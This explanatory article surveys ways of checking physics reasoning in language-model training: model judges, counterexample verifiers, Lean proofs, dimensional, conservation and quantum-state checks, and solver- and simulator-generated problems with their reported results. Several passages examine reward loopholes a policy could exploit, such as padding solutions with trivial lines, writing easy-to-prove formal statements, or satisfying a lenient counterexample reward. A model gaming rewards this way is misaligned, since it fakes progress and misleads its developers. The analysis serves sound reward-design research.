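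A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compares the response with a reference solution, finds the first deviation, and classifies it as a misread problem, a misapplied concept or a calculation error. The policy receives feedback on the error and writes a second version, whose reward determines the update. Python runs only after GPT-4o has found a calculation error, to compute the correct value for the feedback.

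Jaiswal and colleagues trained four small models, with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 2,494 physics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 11 to 21 percentage points compared with prompting the untrained models to reason step by step. In the best case, the share of wrong answers with a calculation error fell from 56.9% to 23.5%. The share with a conceptual error fell less, from 89.7% to 68.7% in the best case. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning with a plain answer check, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from locating the error and how much from GPT-4o's feedback.

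The formula also has loopholes. Adding ten trivial but correct lines at the start would raise the reward for the solution with the error in line 2 from 0.29 to 12/17, or 0.71. Training also skips any first attempt that scores above 0.9, so it treats a ten-step solution with an error in the last step (10/11, or 0.91) as correct. A judge that looks for deviations from one reference solution may also reject a valid alternative route. Any reward of this kind can penalize a useful wrong turn that the solver later corrects.

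### A separate verifier for each theorem

Some steps in a derivation are general claims, and a single counterexample refutes a false one. A short program can check a proposed counterexample without judging any prose. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, used this idea to build a training set from theorems in undergraduate algebra and real analysis. They removed one hypothesis from each theorem, which often makes it false.

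One example is the theorem that if p is prime and divides ab, then p divides a or b. Without the word "prime" the claim is false, and p = 4, a = 2, b = 2 is a counterexample. The verifier for this claim would test whether 4 divides 2 × 2 and whether 4 divides neither a nor b. In general, each verifier returns true or false for every hypothesis that remains after one is dropped, and for the negation of the conclusion.

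Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the verifiers, but no language model takes part in checking once training starts. The code is fixed, and a typical check takes 0.13 seconds. Gemini wrote verifiers for 12,376 claims, of which 4,707 survived filtering. One of the paper's authors then examined 177 verdicts by hand and agreed with 97.7% of them. Two of the 101 accepted counterexamples were invalid, and two of the 76 rejected ones were valid.

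Zouak and colleagues first trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate correct counterexamples. Its success rate on new false claims rose only from 30% to 35%, and its accuracy at recognising 347 true theorems fell from 27% to zero. Every statement in its training data had been false, so it had learned to produce a counterexample whatever the question. RLVR with the verifiers then raised success on false claims to 50%. Accuracy on true theorems rose to 65% with an all-or-nothing reward, but only to 34% when the reward gave partial credit for satisfying the hypotheses.

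The all-or-nothing reward also has a loophole: it gives full marks to any answer that makes the conclusion false, even if the hypotheses don't hold. In the example above, p = 4, a = 1, b = 1 would earn full marks although 4 doesn't divide 1. After training, 59% of the model's answers made the conclusion false, and 50% were valid counterexamples. The difference between these two rates was slightly larger with partial credit, so the policy doesn't seem to have exploited the loophole.

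### Proof assistants

The strictest step checkers are proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and assumptions by the rules of logic. Lean is the one AI developers use most. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks them. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it.

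Lean is stricter than a computer algebra system about conditions. SymPy simplifies x/x to 1 without checking that x is nonzero, whereas a Lean proof of x/x = 1 has to include a proof that x is nonzero. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) give a small example from mechanics in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*. They define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and define its kinetic energy as ½mv². They then prove that this energy is never negative. The proof substitutes the formula for kinetic energy, retrieves the fact that the mass is positive, and calls a routine that combines this fact with the rule that squares are never negative. Without the condition on the mass, the proof would fail because the theorem would be false.

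Checking proofs in Lean gives a training reward that is very hard to cheat. A developer supplies a formal statement, the policy writes a proof, and the reward is 1 if Lean accepts it without gaps or extra axioms. Specialised provers such as DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof learned through this kind of reinforcement learning. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a success, since the statement may be true and the proof merely incomplete.

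Proof assistants have advanced furthest in mathematics. Mathlib, Lean's main library, held 289,120 theorems in September 2026. Some new results now come with a formal proof. Krippendorf and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under an outside force. OpenAI released a Lean version alongside the proof.

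Physics has less formalised material to build on than mathematics. Its counterpart to Mathlib is Physlib, which Tooby-Smith helps to maintain. It covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory and string theory. Formalisation has already exposed mistakes in published work. Krippendorf and colleagues give the example of a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with extra Higgs particles, whose stability condition missed some edge cases.

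Tyler Josephson and co-workers have formalised derivations in chemical physics, models of chemical reactors at constant temperature and, in 2026, the calculation of a material's surface area. *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) cites their work as one precedent for bringing electronic circuits into Lean. To produce more training material, *PhysProver* (2026) prompts Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn an existing physics theorem into ten new conjectures for a prover to attempt.

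Gaps in the libraries can put even textbook problems out of reach. *AxQM* (2026), a benchmark of quantum mechanics proofs in Lean, is limited to systems that finite matrices can describe, because Mathlib supports those well. This excludes the derivation of a(t), because no finite matrices satisfy [a, a†] = 1. For any two finite matrices, AB and BA have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), so the trace of [a, a†] would be zero, but the trace of the identity matrix equals its size.

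### From the problem in words to the formal statement

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. Krippendorf and colleagues stress that it does not check whether the statement expresses the physical argument, or whether its assumptions suit the system being studied. Both questions require scientific judgement, and the second may also require experiments.

In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) measured how far a formal statement can differ from the original problem. One physicist, working with language models for a month, translated 200 university-level physics problems and their solutions into Lean. All 200 proofs pass Lean's checker, but more than 75% of the quantum mechanics proofs replace the physical objects with simpler mathematical ones.

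One of these proofs expands a†a, the operator from the oscillator problem, in terms of position q and momentum p. In suitable units, a = (q + ip)/√2 and a† = (q − ip)/√2, so

a†a = ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq))

For the physical operators, qp − pq = i, and the last term contributes −½, which accounts for the constant ħω/2 in the oscillator's energy. The Lean version declares q and p to be complex numbers, for which qp − pq is zero, so the constant disappears. The proof is valid for complex numbers but does not apply to the physical operators.

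In other cases, the hypotheses contain most of the physics. The dataset's proof of the Heisenberg equation assumes how the time-evolution operators change, much as line 2 of the a(t) derivation assumes the equation of motion. A proof about the energy of a charge in an electric field skips the integral that defines the potential, and Lean verifies only that x − 0 = x.

This matters for training because a policy could learn to write statements that are easy to prove. Meadows and colleagues tested several models on translating only the problem statements. Kimina, a seven-billion-parameter model built for such translations, produced code that Lean accepted in 51.5% of cases, but a model judge found that only 10.5% of its statements preserved the logic of the original. Lean accepted just 14.5% of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, though 76.5% preserved the logic. If Lean's acceptance were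 the reward, Kimina would score higher. It is safer to reward only proofs of statements that someone has already checked.

Checking the steps of a derivation automatically is an open problem. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), who built *Physics Supernova* to solve physics olympiad problems, noted that no automatic method reliably verifies the path from a problem in words to its formulas. Their reviewing tool is a language model that works in plain text, and it added about one point out of 30 to the system's score on the 2025 olympiad's theory paper. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. Reading everything isn't practical either. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, runs to 13 million lines.

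One partial remedy is to test definitions as programmers test code, by proving that they have the properties physicists expect, such as known special cases, symmetries and limits. Language models are good at proposing such tests. For the oscillator, requiring a proof that qp − pq = i would have been enough, because this is impossible when q and p are complex numbers.

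## Checking physical constraints

A program can test both answers and definitions against known special cases, symmetries and limits. These checks need no reference answer, so the program can run them even on unsolved problems.

An exercise from first-year mechanics shows how wrong an answer can be and still pass. In an Atwood machine, two masses m₁ and m₂ hang from the ends of a light string that runs over a light, frictionless pulley. The downward acceleration of m₁ is

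a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

Suppose that a response gives this formula instead:

a = g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²)

For masses of 3 kg and 1 kg, the correct acceleration is 0.5g, but the wrong formula gives 0.8g.

### Dimensions

In mechanics, the dimension of a quantity is a combination of mass, length and time, which a program can store as a vector of three exponents. Acceleration is a length divided by a time squared, so its vector is (0, 1, −2). Force is mass times acceleration, so its vector is (1, 1, −2). Other fields need further base quantities, such as temperature and electric current, but the method is the same. The program starts at the bottom of the formula's expression tree and works upwards:

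```
dim(number)         = (0, 0, 0)
dim(symbol)         = the vector listed for that symbol
dim(A × B)          = dim(A) + dim(B)
dim(A / B)          = dim(A) − dim(B)
dim(A to the n)     = n × dim(A)
dim(A + B), (A − B) = dim(A) if dim(A) = dim(B), otherwise reject
dim(sin A), (exp A) = (0, 0, 0) if dim(A) = (0, 0, 0), otherwise reject
```

The program accepts a formula if the vector for the whole expression matches that of the quantity the question asks for. In the wrong Atwood formula, m₁² and m₂² both have the vector (2, 0, 0), so the program can add and subtract them. Dividing the difference by the sum gives (0, 0, 0), and multiplying by g gives (0, 1, −2), which is an acceleration, so the formula passes. If the response had contained m₁² − m₂ instead, the program would have rejected it at the subtraction.

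This arithmetic is exact and very fast, but it can't detect a wrong sign or distinguish torque from energy, which both have the vector (1, 2, −2). It also works only while the quantities are still symbols. The formula v = 9.8t is correct for a falling stone in SI units, but the program treats 9.8 as a pure number, so it gives the right side the dimensions of time instead of speed.

Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, used these rules to train a language model that finds formulas from tables of measurements. They generated about 160,000 formulas at random, assigned physical quantities to the variables from a list of 127, and discarded assignments that broke the rules. The remaining formulas are dimensionally consistent but not necessarily laws of nature. During training, a formula that fails the same dimensional check gets no reward, however well it fits the data. A formula that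 passes is rewarded according to its fit and structure. Real measurements would be harder to handle, because a fitted constant can have its own units. For example, the 5 in F = 5x may be a spring constant in newtons per metre.

### Limits, symmetries and ranges

To check a limiting case, a program substitutes a special value into the formula, simplifies it, and compares the result with the one required in that case. Substitution sometimes gives 0/0, as it does for (1 − cos x)/x² at x = 0. The program then has to compute the limit, which is ½, with a computer algebra system. A symmetry check transforms the inputs and tests whether the output changes as the symmetry requires. A range check evaluates the formula at sample points and tests for impossible values, such as a probability above 1, a negative mass or a temperature below absolute zero.

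The wrong Atwood formula passes all of these:

| Check | What the program does | Correct behaviour | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting case | Sets m₂ = m₁ | a = 0, because the masses balance | 0 |
| Limiting case | Sets m₂ = 0 | a = g, because m₁ falls freely | g |
| Symmetry | Swaps m₁ and m₂ | a changes sign | Changes sign |
| Sign and range | Tries masses with m₁ > m₂ | a lies between 0 and g | 0.8g for 3 kg and 1 kg |

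Physical constraints are necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient. For example, the acceleration of an ideal Atwood machine with masses m₁ and m₂ must have the right units, be zero when the masses are equal, and approach g when m₁ is much larger than m₂. Every formula of the form g(m₁ⁿ − m₂ⁿ)/(m₁ⁿ + m₂ⁿ) with a positive n meets these constraints, but only n = 1 is correct.

### Conservation laws

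A conservation check computes a quantity such as energy or momentum before and after an event and compares the totals. An energy check catches the error in the Atwood machine example. When m₁ has fallen a distance h from rest, the masses have lost potential energy (m₁ − m₂)gh and gained kinetic energy ½(m₁ + m₂)v², where v² = 2ah. With masses of 3 kg and 1 kg, the loss is 2 kg × gh. The wrong formula gives v² = 1.6gh, which makes the gain 3.2 kg × gh, so the program rejects the formula because the gain doesn't equal the loss.

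Only the correct acceleration balances the energy, so in this problem the check is as reliable as comparing with a reference answer. But writing the check requires most of the derivation, and the check is only as reliable as the writer's assumptions. A heavy pulley takes up some of the energy as it turns, so a check that ignored this would reject the correct answer and accept the formula for a light pulley.

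Conservation laws often allow more than one outcome. Suppose a 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg ball at rest, head-on, and the collision is elastic, meaning that it conserves kinetic energy. The total momentum is 6 kg m/s and the kinetic energy is 9 J. The correct final speeds, 1 m/s for the first ball and 4 m/s for the second, preserve both totals. Speeds of 3 m/s and 0 also preserve both, but the first ball would have to pass through the second. Checking that the ball in front is not the slower one rules out this solution.

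If the balls stick together instead, they move off at 2 m/s and their kinetic energy falls to 6 J, because the rest becomes heat. A program that required kinetic energy to be conserved would reject the correct answer.

### Quantum states and operators

Quantum mechanics has many such constraints because it restricts which matrices can represent physical things. A matrix for a measurable quantity must be Hermitian, meaning it equals its conjugate transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged and the sign of every imaginary part reversed). This guarantees that measurements give real numbers. The matrix U that carries an isolated system forward in time must be unitary, meaning U times its conjugate transpose is the identity matrix. This keeps the total probability at 1.

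A density matrix describes the state of a quantum system, including one about which an observer has only partial information. It must be Hermitian, its trace must be 1, and none of its eigenvalues may be negative. The last condition is called positivity. For a system with two levels, the diagonal entries are the probabilities of finding it in each level. Consider this candidate:

ρ = [[0.6, 0.6], [0.6, 0.4]]

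It is real and symmetric, so it is Hermitian, and its trace is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Its eigenvalues solve

λ² − λ + (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0

which gives λ = (1 ± √1.48)/2, or about 1.11 and −0.11. The eigenvalues of a density matrix are themselves the probabilities of the outcomes of a possible measurement, so a negative one is impossible and the program rejects the matrix. A check of only the trace and the symmetry would have accepted it.

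If the off-diagonal entries are 0.2 instead of 0.6, the matrix becomes [[0.6, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4]]. Its eigenvalues are about 0.72 and 0.28, and it passes every test. It describes a possible state, but perhaps not the one in the problem. If the correct off-diagonal entry is −0.2, an experiment could detect the error. The probability of finding the system in an equal superposition of the two levels is 0.5 plus that entry, so the response gives 0.7 instead of 0.3. With this diagonal, any real off-diagonal entry from −0.489 to 0.489 passes.

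Rounding can push a correct answer just outside that range. If the exact entry is √0.24 ≈ 0.4899 and a response rounds it to 0.49, one eigenvalue becomes −0.0001. A strict positivity check would reject the answer, so the program needs a small tolerance.

Unitarity is similarly weak evidence of correctness. The identity matrix is unitary, but it describes a system in which nothing changes. The rule also applies only to isolated systems. When light leaks out from between two mirrors, the light alone does not evolve unitarily, although the light and its surroundings together do.

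### From prose to a matrix

All these tests are easy once the program has a matrix or formula in the right form. Qu and colleagues had to extract these from free text when they built QuantumQA, a dataset of 92,749 quantum mechanics problems with solutions. Their scientific execution suite has 12 scripts in two groups. The mathematical scripts test whether formulas are equivalent and numbers are correct, while the physical scripts test rules such as unitarity and the trace and positivity of density matrices. Qu and colleagues used the suite to filter the dataset and to help compute a training reward.

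A response goes through three stages:

1. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the response and extracts the numbers, matrices or formulas that a script needs.
2. A program converts them into typed objects, such as an array of complex numbers, and passes them to the script as arguments.
3. The script runs and returns true or false. If the language model couldn't extract valid arguments, the suite marks the response as unparsable.

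Because a language model does the parsing, the suite can handle responses that a set of search patterns might miss, such as one that describes a state in a sentence, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an off-diagonal term of 0.6, without writing out a matrix. But only the steps after parsing are deterministic, so the suite as a whole, like the SymPy step checker, is not a rule-based verifier. If GPT-4o miscopies the off-diagonal term as 0.2, the script will approve the resulting valid matrix, even though the state in the response is invalid.

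One of the dataset's examples shows why the suite needs both groups of scripts. A particle of mass m sits in a square well, a one-dimensional box of width L with walls it can't penetrate. Its energy levels are

Eₙ = n²π²ħ²/(2mL²)

and the question asks for the energy when n = 0. The solution substitutes zero and gets E = 0. The mathematical check passes because the substitution is right. The physical check fails because n starts at 1. By the uncertainty principle, a particle confined to a box can't have exactly zero momentum, so its energy can't be zero either. Putting n = 0 into the wave function makes it zero everywhere, which would mean that there is no particle in the box.

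Qu and colleagues present this as a physical error by the model, but the question is about a state that doesn't exist. The check is at least as useful for removing bad questions as for marking answers. The check also has to match the system. The oscillator Hamiltonian ħωa†a omits the constant ħω/2, so its lowest energy is exactly zero. A script that required a positive energy for every confined system would reject that correct value.

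QuantumQA includes the oscillator problem too, with the task of proving that the commutator [a(t), a†(t)] doesn't change with time. The suite confirms this with SymPy. For a(t) = a(0)e^(−iωt), the two phase factors cancel and the commutator stays at 1. They also cancel for a(0)e^(+iωt), so a test of the commutator alone would accept the answer with the wrong sign. It would catch the mistake of describing leaking light by only multiplying a(t) by a decaying factor, because the commutator would then shrink towards zero.

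Qu and colleagues compared the suite with a learned scorer on 500 sampled solutions. The suite passed 191 and the scorer passed 324. Both passed 166, only the scorer passed 158, and only the suite passed 25. The 158 include solutions with formatting problems and small numerical deviations as well as real violations of physics, so the comparison doesn't show how often the suite was wrong. The physical checks seemed to help in training, since removing them lowered the score on multi-step problems from 0.680 to 0.640.

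### Requiring the response to show its checks

*SciIF* tests whether a response includes written checks of its own work. Each of its 334 problems comes with one or more of ten requirements. For example, a response may have to give units and a short dimensional check, or show by substitution that its solution satisfies a boundary condition.

Where possible, programs mark the response by comparing numbers within a tolerance, parsing formulas, testing any units and dimensions the response states, and substituting boundary or limiting values. When no rule applies or a program can't parse the text, two model judges, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, decide instead. The response meets the requirement only if both judges agree that it does. They are instructed to look for explicit evidence and not to fill in missing steps.

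The fallback matters because programs can do little to check several of the requirements. One is that the response must state where an approximation is valid and how it fails outside that range. The two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, initially applied very different standards, with pass rates of 68.7% and 88.0% respectively. After the developers wrote explicit thresholds into the prompt, the rates were 79.1% and 81.4%.

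The strongest models in the January 2026 study answered more than 80% of the problems correctly, but on problems with several requirements, the best model met all of them only 29.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the boundary-condition requirement in 74.8% of cases but the units requirement in only 38.3%. These figures measure what models write down, so a correct answer with the right units still fails the units requirement if it doesn't include a written unit check.

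### Physical laws as a training reward

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of conservation laws as a reward. The team compiled a library of 147 physical laws, which a language model used to write a separate checker for each training problem. A checker runs about seven tests on average. Some check for violations of laws such as energy conservation or the balance of forces, some check whether the intermediate results agree with one another, and others change an input and check whether the output responds correctly.

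The policy writes its solution as pseudocode, which a small language model translates into Python so that the checker can run it. In one problem, a ball's speed should grow with the square root of the radius R of a curved track. The checker runs the program again with R increased by 10% and tests whether the speed rises by a factor of √1.1, or about 1.049. A program that always returned the right number for the original radius would fail. The reward from the checker is the share of tests that the response passes.

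These tests compare the response with physical laws, but the model that writes the tests has access to the reference solution, so the method still needs solved problems. The checkers for all 1,080 problems cost only $5.35 in total.

With an eight-billion-parameter model, the results on PhysReason, a physics benchmark, were:

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% |
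| Final answer only | 32.8% |
| Final answer and physical tests | 45.3% |
| Final answer, physical tests and a score for setting up the problem | 47.9% |

The gain is large, but these runs differ in more than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the models with physical tests were trained on solutions rewritten in the new format, while the answer-only model was trained on the originals. Without this earlier training, the full reward reached 37.3%, compared with 31.4% for a model judge given the reference solution. The test set also has only about 120 problems. The physical tests probably help, but by less than the gain in the table.

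Physical constraint checks may help partly because they distinguish between wrong answers. With the answer reward alone, all responses received the same reward in 29.9% of groups of eight, so those groups provided no training signal. Adding the checker reduced this share to 9.3%.

The checkers made mistakes in both directions. Among correct responses whose code ran, 4.9% failed every test. Yang and colleagues put the false positive rate at 15.8%, mostly because of errors that no test covered. Two of their cases show how this happens:

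- A response solved a problem about a gas correctly but counted work done on the gas as positive, while the checker counted work done by the gas. Both conventions are standard. Four of the nine tests failed, and the response earned 0.56.
- A response about an electrical circuit calculated the right bandwidth, R/L, in its code but wrote R/(2L) as its final answer. It passed every test and earned 1.0 from the checker.

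The final-answer reward is there to catch errors like the one in the circuit problem.

*Physics-R1*, by Yang (a different author), gives a less favourable result. It compares a plain right-or-wrong reward with one that adds small amounts for a boxed answer, units and a readable fraction, and subtracts 0.25 if the answer violates an energy or momentum balance by more than 5%. The units term checks that SymPy recognises the unit names but not that they suit the quantity, so it would reward a speed given in kilograms. In Yang's worked example, the correct answer is 19.6. A response of 42.0 with units and a fraction receives 0.45, while a response of 19.8 with units but no fraction receives 0.25.

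The model trained with the plain reward scored 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points higher on three of four open-ended benchmarks and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. The comparison used only one training run per reward, and repeated runs with the plain reward varied considerably on the benchmark with the largest gap. The experiment is better evidence against rewarding the appearance of physics than against rewarding consistency with physical laws.

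Using a model judge to check physical constraints doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) had a judge score the units, the physical principle and the reasoning as well as the answer. On physics problems with images, one model scored 17.8% with this reward and 18.3% with a reward for format and answer accuracy. A second model scored 4.9% with the judge's reward and 8.5% with the other, although its results with the judge's reward varied a lot between runs.

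*SciIF* also trains a model, basing 70% of the reward on meeting the written requirements and 30% on a correct answer. A wrong answer that meets every requirement therefore scores 0.7, more than the 0.3 for a correct answer that meets none. The share of responses that met all their requirements rose from 3.1% to 7.0%. The effect on correctness is unclear because the paper reports the final figure as 31.7% in one place and 25.7% in another.

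*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) compared two rewards for training a seven-billion-parameter model to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow and waves. The model solved 58% of its training tasks at the first attempt when the reward depended only on whether the program ran validly, and 71% when the reward also depended on how close the output came to a hidden reference solution. About the same share of its programs ran in both cases.

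## Solvers and simulators that supply the problems and the answers

The hidden reference solutions in that experiment came from programs. Programs can also supply the answers to ordinary written problems if the developer starts from a situation that a solver can handle and turns it into a question. Textbooks and exams contain a limited number of physics problems with reliable answers, but a solver can produce as many as a training run needs.

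The procedure has four steps:

1. A program picks a configuration, such as the length of a beam and the position of its supports and loads.
2. A solver computes the quantity of interest, either exactly by algebra or approximately by numerical methods.
3. A language model or a set of sentence templates words the configuration as a question.
4. The dataset stores the question with the solver's result as the reference answer.

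During training, an ordinary answer checker compares each response with the stored result. The solver runs once per problem, no matter how many responses the policy writes.

### What the solver guarantees

If the solver has no bugs, an exact solution is correct for the configuration it was given. But the policy is given only the written question. If the wording leaves out a load or reverses a force, the stored answer is for a different problem, and the checker rejects correct answers to the question as written.

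A numerical solution can also be inaccurate for the very configuration being simulated. Suppose a simulator follows a stone falling from rest, with g = 9.8 m/s², in steps of 0.1 s. It moves the stone through each step at the speed the stone had when the step began, so it underestimates the distance fallen. After 2.0 s it gives 18.62 m, while the exact value, ½gt², is 19.6 m. If 18.62 m is the stored answer, a correct response would differ from it by 5.3%, and a checker with a 5% tolerance would reject that response.

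The usual safeguard is to repeat the calculation with a smaller step. Steps of 0.05 s give 19.11 m, a change of 2.6%, so the first result still depended on the step size and had not converged. This test does not require the exact answer. Real simulators use better methods and much smaller steps, but they also handle harder problems, such as chains of collisions in which a small early error grows.

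### Beams with exact answers

*BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026) applied the procedure to a standard exercise in structural engineering. A horizontal beam rests on two supports, a load pushes down on it, and the task is to find the force each support exerts on it, called a reaction. One support is a pin, which holds the beam vertically and horizontally, and the other is a roller, which holds it only vertically. With no horizontal loads, two equations determine the two reactions: the vertical forces must add to zero, and so must their moments (force times distance) about any point.

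The training set combines three beam lengths, three loads and 21 load positions to make 189 configurations, each with a single load and a support at each end. A modified version of SymBeam, a Python library built on SymPy, solved each one exactly. A seven-billion-parameter language model then wrote four differently worded questions for each configuration, 756 in total.

In one of them, a load of 3P acts at 0.9L on a beam of length 2L, with the pin at the left end. Taking moments about the pin removes its reaction from the equation:

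R_roller × 2L = 3P × 0.9L, so R_roller = 1.35P

Balancing the vertical forces then gives R_pin = 3P − 1.35P = 1.65P. The pin carries more because the load is closer to it. The dataset stores the same two values.

This question describes a downward load of −3P, which indicates the direction with both the word "downward" and the minus sign. Read literally, a negative downward load pushes up, and both reactions change sign. Most readers would guess that the load is meant to push down, but the stored answer is right only under that reading.

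The required format earned one third of the reward and a correct answer earned two thirds. The checker extracts the numbers that multiply P from the boxed text and compares them with the stored numbers, ignoring their order, so it accepts a response that swaps the two supports. One response from the trained model stated that the pin pushes the beam down and the roller pushes it up. The checker still marked it correct because both boxed numbers were right, although the vertical forces would not balance.

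The problems are also less varied than they seem, with only 33 different answers across the 189 configurations. The reactions depend on the load's size and its position as a fraction of the beam's length. The dataset defines positions as fractions, so changing the length doesn't change the answer. The checker also ignores order, so a load at 30% of the length has the same accepted answer as one at 70%.

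The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from reasoning written by the full DeepSeek-R1. Hage and Buehler trained it with GRPO in groups of four, adjusting only about 37 million added parameters. They then tested it on 24 beams with a length and load that were not in the training set. Four had one load and supports at the ends, eight had several loads, and twelve had one or both supports moved inwards. The best results came after 80 to 120 training examples:

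| Measure | Before training | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|
| First response correct (pass@1) | 12.5% (3 beams) | 20.8% (5 beams) |
| At least one of seven responses correct (pass@7) | 29.2% (7 beams) | 41.7% (10 beams) |
| At least four of seven responses correct | 0% | 4.2% (1 beam) |

After that, Pass@7 on beams with several loads kept improving until the run ended at 360 examples, while Pass@7 on beams with moved supports declined.

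### A template or the laws of equilibrium?

Hage and Buehler conclude that the model learned a procedural template for solving the training problems and did not learn the equations of equilibrium. A plausible template is easy to write down. If the supports are at the ends of a beam of length ℓ, a load W at position x gives

R_roller = Wx/ℓ

With several loads, the contributions simply add up, so the template still works. If the pin is at a and the roller at b, the correct formula is

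R_roller = W(x − a)/(b − a)

and the template fails. For example, take a beam of length 9L with supports at 0.9L and 8.1L, and loads of 13P at the left end and in the middle. The correct reactions are 21.125P at the pin and 4.875P at the roller, but the template gives 19.5P and 6.5P. The two formulas agree on all 189 training configurations, where a = 0 and b = ℓ, so even a perfect verifier could not have rewarded one over the other.

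This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is weak. Each beam counts for four percentage points, and the gain in pass@1 is two beams. The paper's main example of a late failure also points to a different cause. In that problem, a single load of 13P acts at the middle of a beam supported at 0.9L and 8.1L. Each support carries 6.5P by symmetry, and the template also gives 6.5P, so a model that had learned only the template would have answered correctly. The best saved version solved the problem after its first moment equation led to a contradiction and it started again from the other support. The final version began sensibly but then produced a jumble of languages and meaningless phrases.

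That looks more like damage from overtraining. The run left out the limit on update size and the penalty for drifting from the original model, both part of DeepSeek's version of GRPO. The model's scores on mathematics competitions were level or slightly higher at its best point, but they also fell later in training.

Hage and Buehler leave open whether the narrow training set or the outcome rewards caused the failure. A second training run that included beams with moved supports would help settle this, and the solver could easily generate those problems. A larger model might also behave differently.

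### Scenes from a physics engine

In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generated much more varied problems with MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how connected objects move. The problems cover pulleys, collisions, springs, rolling and rotating bodies, orbits, rockets that lose mass as they burn fuel, and charged particles in electric and magnetic fields.

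Random combinations of objects seldom make sensible problems, so the team designed a small language for describing scenes. It has three levels:

- A body is a single object with a few adjustable properties, such as a block with a mass or a sphere with a mass and a radius.
- An entity is a group of bodies joined in a physically sensible way, such as a block hanging from a fixed pulley. It has marked points where other entities can attach.
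- A scene consists of randomly chosen entities joined at those points.

Each body comes with a fragment of simulator code and a sentence template. A program assembles the simulation and the description from the same choices, so the two can disagree only if a template is faulty. This is safer than having a language model word each question freely. The scene language also mainly varies properties that affect the answer, such as the mass of a hanging block, but not the length of the string, which usually makes no difference to the motion.

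The scene language also makes the system easier to extend. When Prabhudesai and colleagues asked a language model to build three new exam problems directly in MuJoCo's format, it succeeded with one. With the scene language, it succeeded with all three after minor corrections.

MuJoCo runs each scene and records quantities such as positions, velocities, forces and string tensions. Sometimes a run reaches an event that the description doesn't cover, such as a block hitting a pulley. These events tend to cause a spike in acceleration, so the program looks for values at least five standard deviations from the average over a short window and discards the recording from there on. It then picks a body, a quantity and a time, and writes one of three types of question:

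| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Numeric | What is the velocity of block A at 3 s? |
| Reverse | Block A is moving at 5 m/s after 3 s. How heavy is it? |
| Symbolic | What is the velocity of block A after time t? |

An anonymous earlier draft of *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* includes a numeric question about a level table with a wall, several moving objects and two blocks joined by a spring. The task is to find the speed of one of the joined blocks after 5.44 s, and the simulator's answer is 0.8802 m/s. The published version accepts any answer within 5% of the simulator's value to allow for numerical error, which here would be about 0.836 to 0.924 m/s. One sample response in the draft, 0.88 m/s, would pass, and another, 1.71 m/s, would fail.

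Some generated questions have shortcuts. For example, if a block sits on a movable wedge, a solver may treat the two as one object and still get the right number. To find these questions, the program removes one entity at a time, or replaces a joint with a rigid connection, and runs the simulation again. If the answer stays the same in any of these simpler scenes, the program discards the question, which removes about 15% of them.

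### Gains on olympiad problems

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen family, mostly on about 6,400 numeric questions each. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits each update at the level of the whole response, and replaced problems whose responses all earned the same reward. No real physics problems were in the training data. The test was a set of 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad:

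| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

Each gain amounts to between three and six questions, but all five models improved. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on three other physics benchmarks, by between 3 and 4 percentage points on two of them and by 17.9 points on problems from an Indian entrance exam. The study attributes the 17.9-point gain to the many exam questions close to what the simulator covers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model gained only 3.3 points on 512 mechanics problems from a standard Indian textbook.

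Part of the improvement does not depend on the simulator. When the team trained the smallest model on 17,000 contest mathematics problems instead, its olympiad score rose to 10.0%, a gain more than half as large as the one from simulated physics. The remaining difference of between two and three questions favours the simulator, especially since this comparison used only about 1,000 simulated problems.

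With the same small model, training on numeric questions raised the olympiad score to 13.2%, compared with 7.5% for symbolic questions and 5.8% for reverse ones. Without the shortcut filter, the score from training on numeric questions fell to 7.1%.

Imitation worked less well than reinforcement learning. The team had stronger OpenAI models solve simulated problems, collected 200,000 correct solutions, and trained the 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. Its score on simulated problems rose slightly, but its olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%.

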